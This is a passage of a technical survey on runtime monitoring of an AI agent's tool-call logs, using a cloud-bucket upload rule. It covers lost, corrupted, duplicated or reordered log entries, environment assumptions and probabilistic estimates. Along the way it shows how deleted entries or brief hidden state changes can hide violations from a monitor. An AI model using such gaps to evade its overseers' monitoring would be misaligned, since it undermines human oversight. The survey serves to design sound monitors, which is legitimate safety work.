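A hidden change produces no event, but even when the system does produce one, the log entry can disappear, arrive late or change on its way to the monitor. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, mention the Mars Science Laboratory rover, whose data arrive out of order and sometimes days late, and a debugging channel in ARM processors that can drop data during a burst of events. Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister, in *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces*, add partial instrumentation, sampling and logging failures as causes of missing entries. Some losses are deliberate, since a monitor that skips events needs less time and memory.

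An operator can often repair this kind of damage, for instance by resending entries or keeping a second copy, whereas nobody can recover a value of pub that was never recorded. But the damage also means that the tenth entry in the log may no longer come from the tenth step, and the monitor has relied on that match so far.

### Four kinds of damage

Kauffman and colleagues model an unreliable channel as a "trace mutation", a relation between the trace the system sent and the trace the monitor received. They define four basic mutations, shown here on the trace check-private, upload, close.

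| Mutation | What happens | Possible received trace |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | an entry disappears | upload, close |
| Corruption | an entry turns into any other | check-public, upload, close |
| Stutter | an entry appears twice in a row | check-private, upload, upload, close |
| Reordering | two neighbouring entries swap places | upload, check-private, close |

The monitor knows which mutations are possible but not whether or where one has occurred. In particular, a lost entry leaves no gap marker.

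Loss, corruption, stutter and reordering can all occur in agent logs. A logger that resends an entry after receiving no acknowledgement causes stutter, and two processes writing to one log can cause reordering. If a server reports success for a close that failed, the entry is corrupt even though it reached the log intact. The keyword matching that Kekatos and colleagues use to translate tool names misses some destructive calls, which amounts to loss, and mislabels some harmless ones, which amounts to corruption.

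### Trustworthy verdicts

A verdict is trustworthy for a property and a mutation if, whenever the monitor gives it on the received trace, it would have given the same verdict on the trace that was sent. A property is immune to a mutation if all its verdicts are trustworthy, including ?. (Kauffman and colleagues call this "true-false immunity", to distinguish it from a stricter version for four-valued verdicts.)

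Suppose entries may get lost, and p is a recorded event.

- The verdict false on G ¬p is trustworthy. The monitor gives it only after receiving a p, and loss can't create one.
- The verdict true on F p is trustworthy for the same reason.
- The verdict false on property C (every upload comes straight after a check that found the bucket private) isn't trustworthy. If the agent checks and then uploads, but the check gets lost, the log shows an upload with no check before it.

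Loss can also hide violations of C. If the agent sends check-private, other, upload and the middle entry is lost, the received trace complies with the rule. The monitor never outputs true for C, so under loss none of its verdicts on C are trustworthy.

The next table lists the true and false verdicts that stay trustworthy under each mutation.

| Property | Loss | Corruption | Stutter | Reordering |
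|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬p | false | none | false | false |
| F p | true | none | true | true |
| ¬upload U check-private | none | none | true and false | none |
| C | none | none | none | none |

C fails even under stutter because it requires a check immediately before each upload. If the log repeats an upload, the second copy follows the first instead of a check.

When the bucket's state is hidden, a verdict of false on A (the bucket is never public) still holds if log entries are lost, because the monitor gives it only after an open or check-public entry. But if a run ends with no recorded uploads, a verdict of true on B (no upload goes into a public bucket) may be wrong, because the log may have lost an upload.

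These definitions depend only on what can happen, not on how often it happens. A verdict that is trustworthy under loss therefore remains trustworthy if someone deliberately deletes entries, provided they can't add or alter any.

### One mutation is as bad as any number

Kauffman and colleagues prove that if a verdict is trustworthy under one application of a mutation, it is trustworthy under any number of applications. Suppose a trace loses five entries, one at a time, and the monitor gives the verdict false on what is left. If that verdict is trustworthy under a single loss, the monitor would also have given it before the fifth loss, before the fourth, and so on back to the original trace.

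The proof assumes that the system can produce every sequence of events, so each intermediate trace counts as a possible original. Some agents can't produce every sequence. If an agent always checks the bucket twice before uploading, losing one check can't cause a false alarm about C, but losing both can.

Repeated corruption can turn any trace into any other trace of the same length, so a true or false verdict is trustworthy under corruption only if every run satisfies the property or every run violates it. Repeated loss can remove every entry, and the verdict on an empty trace is ? for all properties except these constant ones. So if a monitor can ever give a true or false verdict on a non-constant property, at least one of the losses that empty the trace must change that verdict. Apart from the constant properties, the only ones unaffected by loss are those like GF p, whose verdict is always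 ?.

Kauffman and colleagues call a property monitorable over an unreliable channel if it is monitorable over a perfect one and immune to the channel's mutations. By this definition, no property worth monitoring is monitorable over a lossy channel. The definition is too strict to be much use for such channels, since an alarm about a recorded deletion is still worth having, so they also consider each verdict separately.

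The theorem also makes immunity easy to test, because an algorithm needs to consider only one mutation:

1. Build the LTL3 monitor for the property.
2. From each reachable state, follow a short sequence of events and its damaged version. One event is enough for loss, corruption and stutter, and reordering needs two.
3. Mark the two resulting states as "must be equivalent", and do the same for the states that each further event leads to from them.
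4. Report that the property is not immune if two states marked in this way have different outputs.

The property ¬upload U check-private fails the test under loss at the initial state. An upload there leads to "false", but if its log entry is lost, the monitor stays in the initial state, whose output is ?.

With n states, m different events and short sequences of length l, the test's running time is proportional to n · m^l, times a factor that depends on the mutation. As l is 1 or 2 for the basic mutations, building the monitor usually takes most of the time, and the engineer has to do that anyway. The test also accepts custom mutations, such as a channel that loses only low-priority messages. Kauffman and colleagues leave to future work a test of whether a single verdict can be trusted under custom mutations. For mutations with short sequences, a search through pairs of states, much like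 the one for diagnosability, should be enough.

### Which common rules survive?

To see how much this matters in practice, Kauffman and colleagues classified the patterns in Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett's survey of specifications. They considered rules that apply to a whole run, which make up 78.9% of the survey.

Rules that something never happens, always holds, happens at some point or happens a limited number of times account for 37.2% of these. According to Kauffman and colleagues, these rules are immune to stutter and reordering and have a trustworthy verdict when entries are lost. This is right for the first three patterns but doubtful for the last. If the rule is "at most two uploads", a duplicate entry can raise the count to three. If the rule limits the number of separate stretches of uploads, swapping two entries can split one stretch into two.

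Precedence rules, such as G(delete → O approve), are immune only to stutter (repeated entries). If the log loses an approval, a permitted deletion looks like a violation. Response rules, such as G(search → F cite), are trivially immune to every kind of log error because their monitors never give a true or false verdict.

The article gives precedence a share of 56.8% and response a share of 5.9%, but these figures appear to be swapped. In the survey itself, response is by far the most common pattern, accounting for 249 of the 438 whole-run rules (56.8%) if chains of responses are included. The article concludes that many of the most common properties can be monitored over unreliable channels. With the figures corrected, this conclusion covers at most 43% of the whole-run rules, and most of the rest have no useful verdict even on a perfect channel.

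### Logs that show where entries are missing

A monitor can do much better if it knows where the log is damaged. Messages from the Mars rover carry sequence numbers, and the entries in an agent's log can too. Suppose entry 7 is *other* and entry 8 is *upload*. Nothing can be missing between them, so the agent has violated C. If the upload is instead entry 9 and entry 8 is missing, entry 8 may have been the check.

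The general method is to replace each doubtful entry with the set of events it could have been. Rania Taleb, Raphaël Khoury and Sylvain Hallé call the resulting sequence a "multi-trace". The monitor then tracks every state it could be in, as it did for hidden values of pub, and gives a true or false verdict only if all these states give the same verdict. *Uncertainty in runtime verification* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) reviews this and other approaches.

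The monitor for C needs three states: "checked" (the last event was check-private), "unchecked" and "violated". The following log is missing one entry, and the operator has removed the result of a check because it might be sensitive.

| Entry | Event | States the monitor could be in | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | check-private | checked | ? |
| 2 | missing | checked, unchecked | ? |
| 3 | upload | unchecked, violated | ? |
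| 4 | check-private or check-public | checked, unchecked, violated | ? |
| 5 | upload | unchecked, violated | ? |
| 6 | upload | violated | false |

The final verdict is correct whatever the missing information was, because two uploads in a row always violate C. A monitor that ignored the gap would have treated the upload at entry 3 as compliant. A monitor that treated the check without a result as failed would have raised the alarm at entry 5, perhaps wrongly.

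If any number of entries can disappear without a marker, a check could have been lost before any upload. The monitor must then always keep "checked" as a possible state just before an upload, so it never returns the verdict false. Tracking several possible states therefore helps only because the numbering shows where entries are missing. Call identifiers, which OpenTelemetry's format includes, are enough to remove duplicates, but they reveal a missing entry only if they are consecutive.

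*Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) presents monitors for several such types of loss. These monitors never raise a false alarm, and they miss as few violations as possible under that constraint. Tracking sets of states can require exponentially many sets, so the paper also presents smaller, approximate monitors for properties with many states.

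Joshi and colleagues instead first test whether the formula tolerates loss. Their offline algorithm determines whether a monitor can soundly check an LTL formula when the loss is transient, meaning that entries eventually get through again. According to Kauffman and colleagues, the test identifies formulas whose verdict, once reached, wouldn't change if the lost entries were restored. *RitHM* (Joshi, 2015) describes a monitoring framework that accepts both complete and lossy traces.

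Other methods carry the uncertainty through the calculation. Martin Leucker and colleagues did this in 2019 for stream monitors, which compute values such as counts from incoming events. Their method requires that the monitor can detect each gap and has a range for the missing values. If an agent may upload at most ten files, and the log contains nine uploads and a gap of three entries, the true count is between nine and twelve, so the verdict is inconclusive. If the log contains eleven uploads, the agent has broken the rule whatever the gap contained.

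David Basin and colleagues developed a logic for auditing incomplete policy logs, with a third truth value for missing information. They also consider logs that disagree. If the agent's log has check-private where the cloud provider's log has check-public, and nobody knows which is right, the cautious choice is to treat both as possible. Another of their algorithms handles entries that arrive out of order, for a logic with time bounds. In *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty*, Wang, Ayoub and colleagues also use three truth values, to check past-time LTL on traces from a "black box" recorder that stores the observed values but not exactly when they occurred.

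### Imprecise numbers

A monitor can also report a number, such as the lowest balance of an account during a run. In *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts*, Gorostiaga and Sánchez ask which values the monitor can rule out after finitely many events. Once the log shows a balance of 40, the lowest balance can't be more than 40. If the log rounds to the nearest ten, the real balance may have been as high as 45, so the monitor can rule out only values above 45.

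This upper limit still holds when entries are lost, because a missing entry can only make the minimum lower. If entries are corrupted, the limit may not hold, since the 40 itself could be wrong.

With infinitely many possible values, the monitor may rule out every wrong answer without ever establishing the right one. Gorostiaga and Sánchez give the example of monitoring the maximum of the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on, where the correct answer is infinity. The monitor eventually rules out each finite number, but it can never confirm infinity because the sequence could still stop growing at any point. Their later version, *General Monitorability of Totally Ordered Verdict Domains*, leaves a systematic analysis of uncertain observations out of scope.

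### EDMon

Monitorability and immunity have so far had separate definitions. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, express both in a logic called EDMon, which adds three kinds of operator to LTL:

- D φ means that the entries sent so far determine φ, so it holds however the run continues.
- ⟨obs*⟩ φ means that φ holds after some finite number of further observations, possibly none.
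- [μ] φ means that φ holds for every trace that the mutation μ could turn the current one into. [μ⁻] φ looks in the other direction, at every trace that μ could have turned into the current one.

Each concept then corresponds to a formula. "Valid" means true in every situation, and "satisfiable" means true in at least one.

| Concept | Condition in EDMon |
|---|---|
| φ is classically monitorable | ¬D¬⟨obs*⟩(D φ ∨ D ¬φ) is valid |
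| φ is weakly monitorable | D φ ∨ D ¬φ is satisfiable |
| The verdict true on φ is trustworthy under μ | D φ → [μ⁻] D φ is valid |
| The verdict false on φ is trustworthy under μ | D ¬φ → [μ⁻] D ¬φ is valid |
| φ is immune to μ | the last two formulas are valid, and so are D φ → [μ] D φ and D ¬φ → [μ] D ¬φ |

For F upload under loss, the third condition holds because restoring a lost entry never removes an upload. Immunity fails because a trace with only one upload may lose it.

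Ferguson and colleagues use the logic to prove again that one mutation is as bad as any number of them. They also found errors in the work of Kauffman and colleagues, who had claimed that the verdict true is trustworthy under loss only for "tolerant" properties, which stay satisfied when extra entries are inserted into the trace. G p is a counterexample. It isn't tolerant, but its monitor never outputs true, so that verdict can't be wrong. F p ∨ G r is among the less trivial counterexamples. Its monitor outputs true exactly when a p arrives, and losing entries can't create a p. But the property isn't tolerant, because inserting one step without p or r into an endless run of r violates it.

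One of the corrections wrongly states that, for any two sets of non-empty finite traces, some fixed number of mutations is enough to turn every trace in the first set into every trace in the second. This fails if one set has no limit on the length of its traces, because turning a single entry into n entries takes at least n − 1 duplications. A later theorem in the same paper sets no limit on the number of mutations and is correct.

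The more useful results assume a limit on the damage. If at most l entries may be corrupt and the monitor has to establish that at least k uploads took place, it should wait until the log contains k + l of them. With up to two corrupt entries, three recorded uploads prove that at least one was real. Ferguson and colleagues show that no weaker condition would be sound. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which concerns a monitor that keeps checking the original property, where knowing l doesn't help.

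They also show that two unreliable logs can together prove compliance that neither could prove alone. Suppose both logs show check-private, upload, close. The first may have swapped one pair of neighbouring entries, and the second may contain one corrupt entry. If the first log had swapped two of these three entries, both would be in the wrong place, and the second log would need two corrupt entries to match. So the first two events were check-private and upload, and this upload complied with C. The third entry remains uncertain because the first log may have swapped it with a fourth.

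EDMon is a language for stating and comparing such results, and it has no monitoring algorithm. In principle, the best condition to monitor for φ is [μ⁻] φ, but existing tools can't process EDMon formulas. Ferguson and colleagues concede that this condition largely restates the problem, and so far they have translated it back into LTL only for the counting rules. They don't analyse how hard it is to decide whether an EDMon formula is valid. They list sound axioms and rules but no complete proof system, which they think is probably impossible. The logic leaves out four-valued verdicts, and it doesn't allow D or the mutation operators inside a temporal operator, so it can't express "from the next step on, the monitor will always know".

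## How far can assumptions about the environment restore verdicts?

If outsiders can change the bucket at any moment, property B (no upload goes into a public bucket) never gets a verdict on a run with uploads, even from a perfect log. Few real buckets can be changed so freely. The owner may know that only the agent's account has permission to change the access setting, or that colleagues who open the bucket leave it open for a while. An environment assumption is a stated limit like these on which executions are possible, and a monitor can use it to infer what the trace leaves out. Tian (2022) points out in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems* that in practice one almost always knows something about a system treated as a black box.

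### A fourth verdict

An assumption can be wrong, so the monitor needs a way to report that the trace contradicts it. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (2019), add a verdict called "out of model", written ×. Let K be the set of executions that the assumption allows, and let K(u) be the executions in K that are compatible with the trace u. The verdict on φ after u, written [u ⊨ φ]_K, is

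- × if K(u) = ∅;
- true if K(u) ≠ ∅ and w ⊨ φ for every w in K(u);
- false if K(u) ≠ ∅ and w ⊨ φ for no w in K(u);
- ? otherwise.

Apart from ×, this is the knowledge verdict for a partial observer, with K in place of the system model S. The condition K(u) ≠ ∅ matters because an empty set would satisfy the definitions of both true and false.

Suppose the bucket starts private and only the agent's open and close calls change whether it is public. The most recent of these calls then determines pub at every step, so the monitor can decide for each upload whether it complied with B.

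| Trace | Verdict on B after each event |
|---|---|
| close, upload, open, upload | ?, ?, ?, false |
| close, upload, check-public | ?, ?, × |
| open, upload, check-private | ?, false, × |

In the first row, the first upload went into a private bucket and the second into a public one. The verdict after the first upload is still ? only because the agent may upload again. In the second row, the check finds the bucket public although the agent has closed it, so somebody else must have opened it. We can't tell from the verdict × whether they opened it before or after the upload.

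In the third row, the monitor reports a violation at the upload, and the next check then proves that someone other than the agent has closed the bucket. If they closed it before the upload, there was no violation. Under an assumption, the verdicts true and false are therefore no longer final. They can change to ×, but not to each other or back to ?, and × is permanent.

An assumption can be written as a formula ψ, but Tian explains why giving an ordinary monitor the implication ψ → φ doesn't work in general. Suppose φ is the citation rule G(search → F cite) and ψ says that the agent never cites anything after its report. After a search and then a report with no citation, every execution that ψ allows violates the rule, so the verdict under the assumption is false. The ordinary verdict on the implication is still ?, because a later citation would violate ψ and so make the implication true.

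### Updating two belief sets

The algorithm of Cimatti and colleagues resembles Bollig's procedure for a partial observer, but it also has to detect a broken assumption.

1. Translate φ and ¬φ into automata, and combine each with a transition system for the assumption. Remove the states from which no allowed infinite execution can continue.
2. Start with two belief sets. One contains the states the system could be in if the whole execution satisfies φ, and the other contains the states it could be in if the execution violates φ.
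3. For each new event, follow all transitions from the states in both sets, and keep only the resulting states that fit the event.
4. Output ? if both sets contain a state, true if only the set for φ does, false if only the set for ¬φ does, and × if both are empty.

The implementation represents each set as one Boolean formula instead of listing its states. The work per event depends on the sizes of the property and the assumption, not on the length of the trace.

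The bucket example needs a different assumption to show the algorithm inferring something hidden. Suppose outsiders may change the bucket, but each value they set lasts at least three steps unless the agent changes it first. The transition system must then store pub and how many steps ago an outsider last changed it.

| Recorded event | States if B holds | States if B fails | Verdict on B |
|---|---|---|---|
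| check-public | public | public | ? |
| upload | private since this step | public, or private since this step | ? |
| check-public | none | public | false |

After the second event, the upload may still have been harmless, because an outsider could have closed the bucket just before it. The next check rules this out by finding the bucket public, since a bucket that had just become private would have to stay private for two more steps. The bucket must therefore have been public throughout. This trace proves a violation of B, but would yield no verdict if outsiders were unrestricted. B is also monitorable again, since any trace can continue with open, upload and check-public, which proves a violation in the same way.

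If the middle event were check-private instead of upload, both sets would be empty after the third event and the verdict would be ×. The trace would show a private value that lasted only one step.

The algorithm also supports resets. Once a verdict is false, the monitor has nothing more to report, but restarting it would discard what it has inferred about the current state. Cimatti and colleagues instead take the union of the two belief sets and evaluate the property again from the next event. In their example, the property is G ¬p and the assumption is that p occurs at most once. The first p makes the verdict false. After a reset, the verdict is true because the monitor still accounts for the earlier p and the assumption rules out another. If p occurs again, the verdict is ×.

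### Checks before and after an upload

One successful check just before an upload is enough for property C, but not for B, even if outsiders' changes always last at least three steps. The private value may already have lasted that long when the check finds it, and a colleague could then open the bucket at the next step. More checks beforehand don't help, because ten private results in a row show only that the bucket has been private for ten steps, and the assumption sets no upper limit on how long a value lasts.

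A second private result straight after the upload does help, because an opening of three steps doesn't fit between the two checks.

The trace check-public, check-private, upload also proves that the upload was safe, as soon as it happens. An outsider must have made the bucket private at the second step, so it stays private for the third and fourth steps. A bucket that has just changed is therefore more predictable here than one that has not changed for an hour.

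A check after the upload can show whether the agent broke the rule, but it comes too late to protect the file. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) makes this distinction between detection and prevention for AI systems in general. Periodic checks can't prevent a violation if the condition can fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action, because evidence that it held at one instant doesn't cover the whole of the next action. Prevention needs something more, such as a bound on changes between observations or a check that forms a single operation with the action.

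### Hidden faults and early warnings

Cimatti and colleagues call a monitor diagnostic if its assumption lets it infer hidden values, and predictive if the assumption lets it infer future ones. The monitor in their factory example does both. Bottles on a belt receive a red ingredient at position 0 and a green one at position 1, and every bottle should contain both at position 2. A hidden fault can make a filling operation fail. The monitor assumes a model of the factory that rules out physically impossible events, such as an ingredient appearing in a bottle after the bottle has left the filling station. In one run, the fault occurs at state 4. The monitor reports a violation at state 6, before the bottle has left position 0, while a monitor without the model reports it only at state 10, when the bottle reaches position 2. Knowing four states earlier might leave enough time to remove the bottle.

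*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) extends the method to systems with numerical variables. Its example is a water heater whose temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step while it is heating and falls by 10 to 20 degrees per step while it isn't. A hidden fault switches it off permanently. The property is that whenever someone switches the heater on, the water eventually reaches 100 degrees. Without a model, no finite trace can refute this. But if the readings are 0, 20 and 10 after someone has switched the heater on, the drop proves that a fault has occurred, so the water will never reach 100 degrees and the verdict is false. If the property instead requires the water to reach 100 degrees within seven steps, the monitor can report some failures three steps early, because water below 40 degrees after four steps can gain at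 most 60 degrees in the remaining three.

The 2019 paper ran a broader test on 55 LTL patterns from the survey by Dwyer and colleagues, assuming that a proposition s changes from false to true at most twice. Eight patterns that had no possible verdict became monitorable. One was the response rule G(p → F s), which a run now violates if p occurs after s has twice become true and then false again. On 500 random traces of 50 states each, the monitors for 15 patterns, including those eight, reached some verdicts earlier with the assumption. This happened on more than 50 traces for only five of the 15. The assumption did not help the other 40 patterns in this test, and the paper acknowledges that it may look artificial. How much an assumption helps depends on whether it concerns the events that the property requires.

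The extra verdicts require more computation. Before any event arrives, the verdict under K is true exactly when every execution in K satisfies the property (provided K isn't empty). Deciding whether this holds is the model-checking problem, as Tian points out, so monitoring under assumptions is at least as hard as model checking and may no longer be lightweight. With numerical variables, the problem is undecidable in general. In the experiments of Cimatti and colleagues, a version that reuses earlier work after each event was about ten times faster than their optimised belief-set algorithm on traces of medium length. It still took 0.9 seconds to check the two heater properties on a trace of three states. That would be too slow for many controllers, but probably acceptable for an agent whose tool calls take seconds. The two bucket assumptions need only a handful of states, so they add negligible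 computation.

Assumptions can also make up for imprecise data. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022) describe stream monitors that represent missing or inexact inputs as symbols and add the assumptions as constraints on them. In general the set of constraints grows with the trace, but for Boolean values and linear arithmetic they can prune it to a constant size without losing any inferences. They tested a prototype on software for car-emission tests and on heart-rate monitoring.

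### Which properties become monitorable?

Henzinger and Saraç, in *Monitorability Under Assumptions* (2020), study how assumptions affect monitorability when the monitor sees every event. They call a property monitorable under an assumption if every prefix the assumption allows has an allowed continuation with a true or false verdict. Given a set K of allowed executions, a property is safe relative to K if every execution in K that violates it has a prefix whose continuations in K all violate it. It is co-safe relative to K if the same holds with satisfaction in place of violation.

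For example, "the agent checks the bucket only finitely often and uploads something at some point" is normally not monitorable once the agent has uploaded something. If we know that every run contains only finitely many checks, the first upload guarantees that the property holds, so the property is co-safe relative to that assumption.

The main theorem is that every Boolean combination of properties that are safe or co-safe relative to an assumption K is monitorable under K. The proof is the classical one, restricted to the continuations that K allows.

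This applies to the bucket if only the agent can change it. B then means that no upload follows an open without a close in between, which is a safety property of the recorded events. If outsiders can change the bucket too, the trace no longer determines pub, and the theorem alone doesn't cover B.

In one of Henzinger and Saraç's examples, an assumption makes a response rule monitorable. The rule is that an acknowledgement follows every request. The assumption is that if a second request arrives before the first has been acknowledged, no acknowledgement will ever come again. Any allowed prefix can continue with two requests in a row, and the verdict is then false. (The formula they print for the assumption lacks a "next" operator. As written, it would rule out every acknowledgement after the first request, but the example works either way.)

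A stronger assumption can also make a monitorable property unmonitorable. An example from the literature, with its events renamed for the bucket, is G ¬open ∧ FG other, which holds when the agent never opens the bucket and, from some point on, does only unrelated work. Without an assumption, this property is monitorable because any prefix can continue with open, which settles the verdict as false. If we assume the agent never calls open, only FG other remains to be decided, and no finite trace is enough to decide it.

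This loss does not make the monitor worse on any execution that the assumption allows, because the lost verdict belonged to executions that the assumption excludes. The problem lies in a definition that counts possible verdicts, as it did for the observer who sees more. Properties that are safe relative to an assumption remain safe under every stronger one, so the monitor is still guaranteed to detect every violation of them.

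A more practical difficulty is not knowing which assumption holds. In another example, the property is that a or b recurs forever. One assumption is that the signal c means a will recur forever, and the other is that c means both a and b will eventually stop. Either assumption alone makes the property monitorable, because c then determines whether the property holds. But an operator who knows only that one of the two is correct can't conclude anything about the property from c. Henzinger and Saraç prove that this problem can't arise if the two assumptions never lead to opposite verdicts on the same trace.

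For any property, one can construct assumptions that make it safe, co-safe or monitorable. For a property such as GF check-private, these assumptions are useless. The one that makes it safe is that the property holds, and the one that makes it co-safe is that the property fails. The one meant to make it monitorable allows no executions at all. A useful assumption has to come from knowledge of the system, because it can't be derived from the formula alone.

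Sometimes an assumption about the environment comes from another monitor. Suppose an agent's deletions must never outnumber its approvals, and its approvals must never outnumber its requests. Checking both rules takes two counters. If a different monitor already enforces the second rule, one counter is enough. Henzinger and Saraç prove a general version for any number of counters.

### Assumptions in real time

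An agent's steps can take seconds or hours, so a limit of three steps is an awkward way to describe what colleagues do. Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) use clock time instead in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*. They express the assumption as a timed automaton and the property as a formula with time intervals, and they keep the same four verdicts.

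The earlier rule requires an a within 10 time units and forbids b for the first 20. Without an assumption, the verdict can't become true until time 20 has passed, and it can never become true if b is hidden. If we assume that b never occurs in the first time unit or within 10 units after an a, then the verdict is true at time 10 when a occurs at times 0 and 10. The monitor doesn't need to see b, because each a rules out b for the next 10 units.

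The method also allows for inexact time stamps. An observation consists of a condition, an interval in which it occurred, and the number of events the observation covers. Suppose a occurs at time 0, once between 6 and 7, and once between 15 and 16. Whatever the exact times are, the protected periods overlap and extend past time 20, so the verdict at time 16 is true.

A clock can have infinitely many values, so the algorithm can't list the possible states. It groups them into zones, each described by limits on the clock values and on the differences between them. After each observation, it updates the reachable zones in three automata: one for the assumption alone, one for the assumption with the property, and one for the assumption with the negated property. The verdict is × if no reachable state in the first automaton can continue as an allowed execution. Otherwise, the verdict is true if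 no reachable state in the automaton with the negated property can continue this way, and false if no reachable state in the automaton with the property can.

Cimatti and colleagues tested this in three simulated settings:

- **A sequence of ten tasks.** Each task followed the previous one after 50 to 100 time units, and the last had to come within 675 units of the first. Over 1,000 random runs, the monitor with the assumption reached a verdict before the tenth event in 522 cases, compared with 33 for the monitor without it. After the tenth event, 510 runs still had no verdict without the assumption, because the first task might have started again later.
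- **A conveyor belt with a hidden, permanent fault.** Normal processing took 8 to 10 time units and faulty processing 7 to 9, and the observed times were uncertain by 2 units. In 1,000 runs with a fault, the monitor found it after the second observation in 93 cases, and the slowest case took 77 observations. Without a model, there would never have been a verdict on the fault.
- **Jobs that share two machines.** As the number of jobs grew from two to nine, the assumption grew from 14 to 14,336 automaton locations, and the longest response time rose from 0.1 milliseconds to about 1.3 seconds.

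In the conveyor-belt setting, observations that are each harmless can together be evidence of a fault. In one worked example, the second processing step could have lasted the normal eight units only if it started at time 10, and it could have started that early only if the first step had ended too soon. At least one of the two steps was therefore faulty, but an operator checking each duration separately would have found nothing wrong.

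All three tests generated their traces from the assumption, so it held in every trace. The tests measure how much a correct assumption helps, but they do not measure how often a real environment would violate it.

### What if the assumption is false?

A verdict that relies on an assumption can be wrong if the assumption is false, and the monitor may never detect this. It outputs × only when the observed trace fits no execution that the assumption allows. Even under a false assumption, every trace the monitor receives may fit some allowed execution, in which case it never outputs ×.

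One such case is the second execution in the first bucket table, where a colleague opens the bucket only for the step of the upload. If we assume that outsiders' changes last at least three steps, the upload was safe, and if the run ends there, the verdict on B is true. In fact the file went into a public bucket. The assumption was false, but the trace is consistent with it, so the verdict never becomes ×.

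The monitor can also report a violation that didn't happen, for example when the trace is check-public, upload, check-public but a colleague made the bucket private for just the upload. Shorter changes by outsiders are more likely to fall between two checks, so the changes that break this assumption are also the hardest to detect.

A long run without × therefore does not confirm the assumption. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* proposes that a monitor of assumptions should distinguish established, violated and unknown conditions, and warns against treating a condition as established just because no violation has been found. The four verdicts don't make this distinction. A verdict of true looks the same whether the cloud provider enforces the assumption or someone merely guessed it.

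The usual defence of such assumptions is that every monitor relies on some. Bollig notes that even the classical theory assumes the monitor sees every proposition. For a bucket whose state isn't in the log, that assumption is far stronger and less plausible than a limit on how often colleagues change the bucket. The unrestricted bucket example also assumes that checks are accurate, that every step leaves an event and that only the agent uploads files. Writing an assumption down at least lets people dispute it and lets the monitor report when the trace contradicts it.

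This is a good argument for stating assumptions, but some are safer to rely on than others. If the provider's access controls let only the agent's account change the bucket, an auditor can inspect the permissions, although an administrator could still alter them. Nobody enforces a habit such as "colleagues usually leave it open for a while". An operator could run one monitor for each assumption on the same trace and label every verdict with its assumption. Tian proves that strengthening an assumption can turn ? into true, false or ×, but never turns true into false or the reverse. If the monitor with the weaker assumption has already reached a verdict, the operator doesn't need the stronger assumption for it.

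## Can probabilities replace an inconclusive verdict?

When outsiders are unrestricted, the verdict on property B (no upload goes into a public bucket) stays inconclusive (?) even if the agent uploads a file right after opening the bucket. A sound monitor has to allow for every possible execution, however unlikely. An owner who knows roughly how often colleagues change the bucket might prefer a number, such as an 80% chance that the bucket was public. Calculating that number requires a model that assigns a probability to each hidden change.

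### Estimating the hidden state

In *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (2011), Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues proposed a method for monitors that skip events to save computing time. They described the system with a hidden Markov model, which has a finite set of states that the observer can't see. At each step the model produces an event and then moves to a next state, both with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

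Write a(i, j) for the probability of moving from state i to state j, and b(j, e) for the probability of event e in state j. The standard "forward algorithm" gives each state a weight, which is the probability of producing the events so far and ending in that state. For the first event, this is the initial probability of j times b(j, e). After each further event e,

new(j) = [sum over all i of old(i) · a(i, j)] · b(j, e)

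Stoller and colleagues run the property's finite automaton alongside the model and keep a weight for every pair of a system state j and an automaton state n:

new(j, n) = [sum over all i, and all m from which e leads to n, of old(i, m) · a(i, j)] · b(j, e)

If one event is missing, the algorithm adds up the possibilities for it:

new(j, n) = sum over all i and m, and all events v that lead from m to n, of old(i, m) · a(i, j) · b(j, v)

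For a gap of unknown length, the monitor does this for each possible length and weights the results by how likely that length is. The probability that the property holds is the total weight of the pairs whose automaton state is accepting, divided by the total weight of all pairs. In effect, it is a belief-set monitor that also records how likely each member of the set is.

Stoller and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Mars rover, using 200 runs that averaged 587 events each. The rule was that a success report must follow every command, with no failure report in between. They hid 47% of the events, grouped the test cases by their predicted probability of satisfying the rule, and compared each group's prediction with the share that actually did. The average difference was about 2 percentage points, compared with 31 for a monitor that ignored the gaps. But the test conditions were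 favourable, because the same simulator produced the training and test runs, and the monitor was given each gap's position, length and associated command.

The method can also be slow. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) reports a high overhead on long sequences of gaps, because the algorithm repeatedly multiplies large matrices. The bucket has only two hidden states, so this doesn't matter there.

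### The bucket with known rates

Suppose that at each step an outsider makes a private bucket public with probability 0.01 and a public one private with probability 0.2. Suppose also that the agent never makes the bucket public or private itself, and that its choice of when to check or upload doesn't depend on the hidden state. The probabilities of these choices are then the same in both states and cancel out.

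B is about pub as well as the recorded events, so its automaton has to read the hidden state too. It starts in "ok" and moves to "violated" at an upload into a public bucket. The recursion gives these weights:

| Recorded event | private, ok | public, ok | private, violated | public, violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| check-private | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| upload | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| check-private | 0.99 · 0.99 = 0.9801 | 0 | 0.01 · 0.2 = 0.002 | 0 |

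After the upload, the probability of a violation is 0.01. After the second check it is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.9801), or about 0.002. It falls because a bucket that had just become public would probably still have been public at that check.

If the agent does other work between the check and the upload, the first check loses value. Let p(n) be the probability that the bucket is public n steps after check-private, with no further checks. Then p(0) = 0 and

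p(n + 1) = 0.8 · p(n) + 0.01 · (1 − p(n)) = 0.01 + 0.79 · p(n)

which gives p(n) = (0.01 / 0.21) · (1 − 0.79ⁿ). The value is 0.01 after one step, about 0.033 after five, and about 0.048 in the long run.

With unrestricted outsiders, the verdict on B is ? for every trace in the next table. The rates separate them clearly.

| Trace | Probability that the upload went into a public bucket |
|---|---|
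| check-private, upload | 0.01 |
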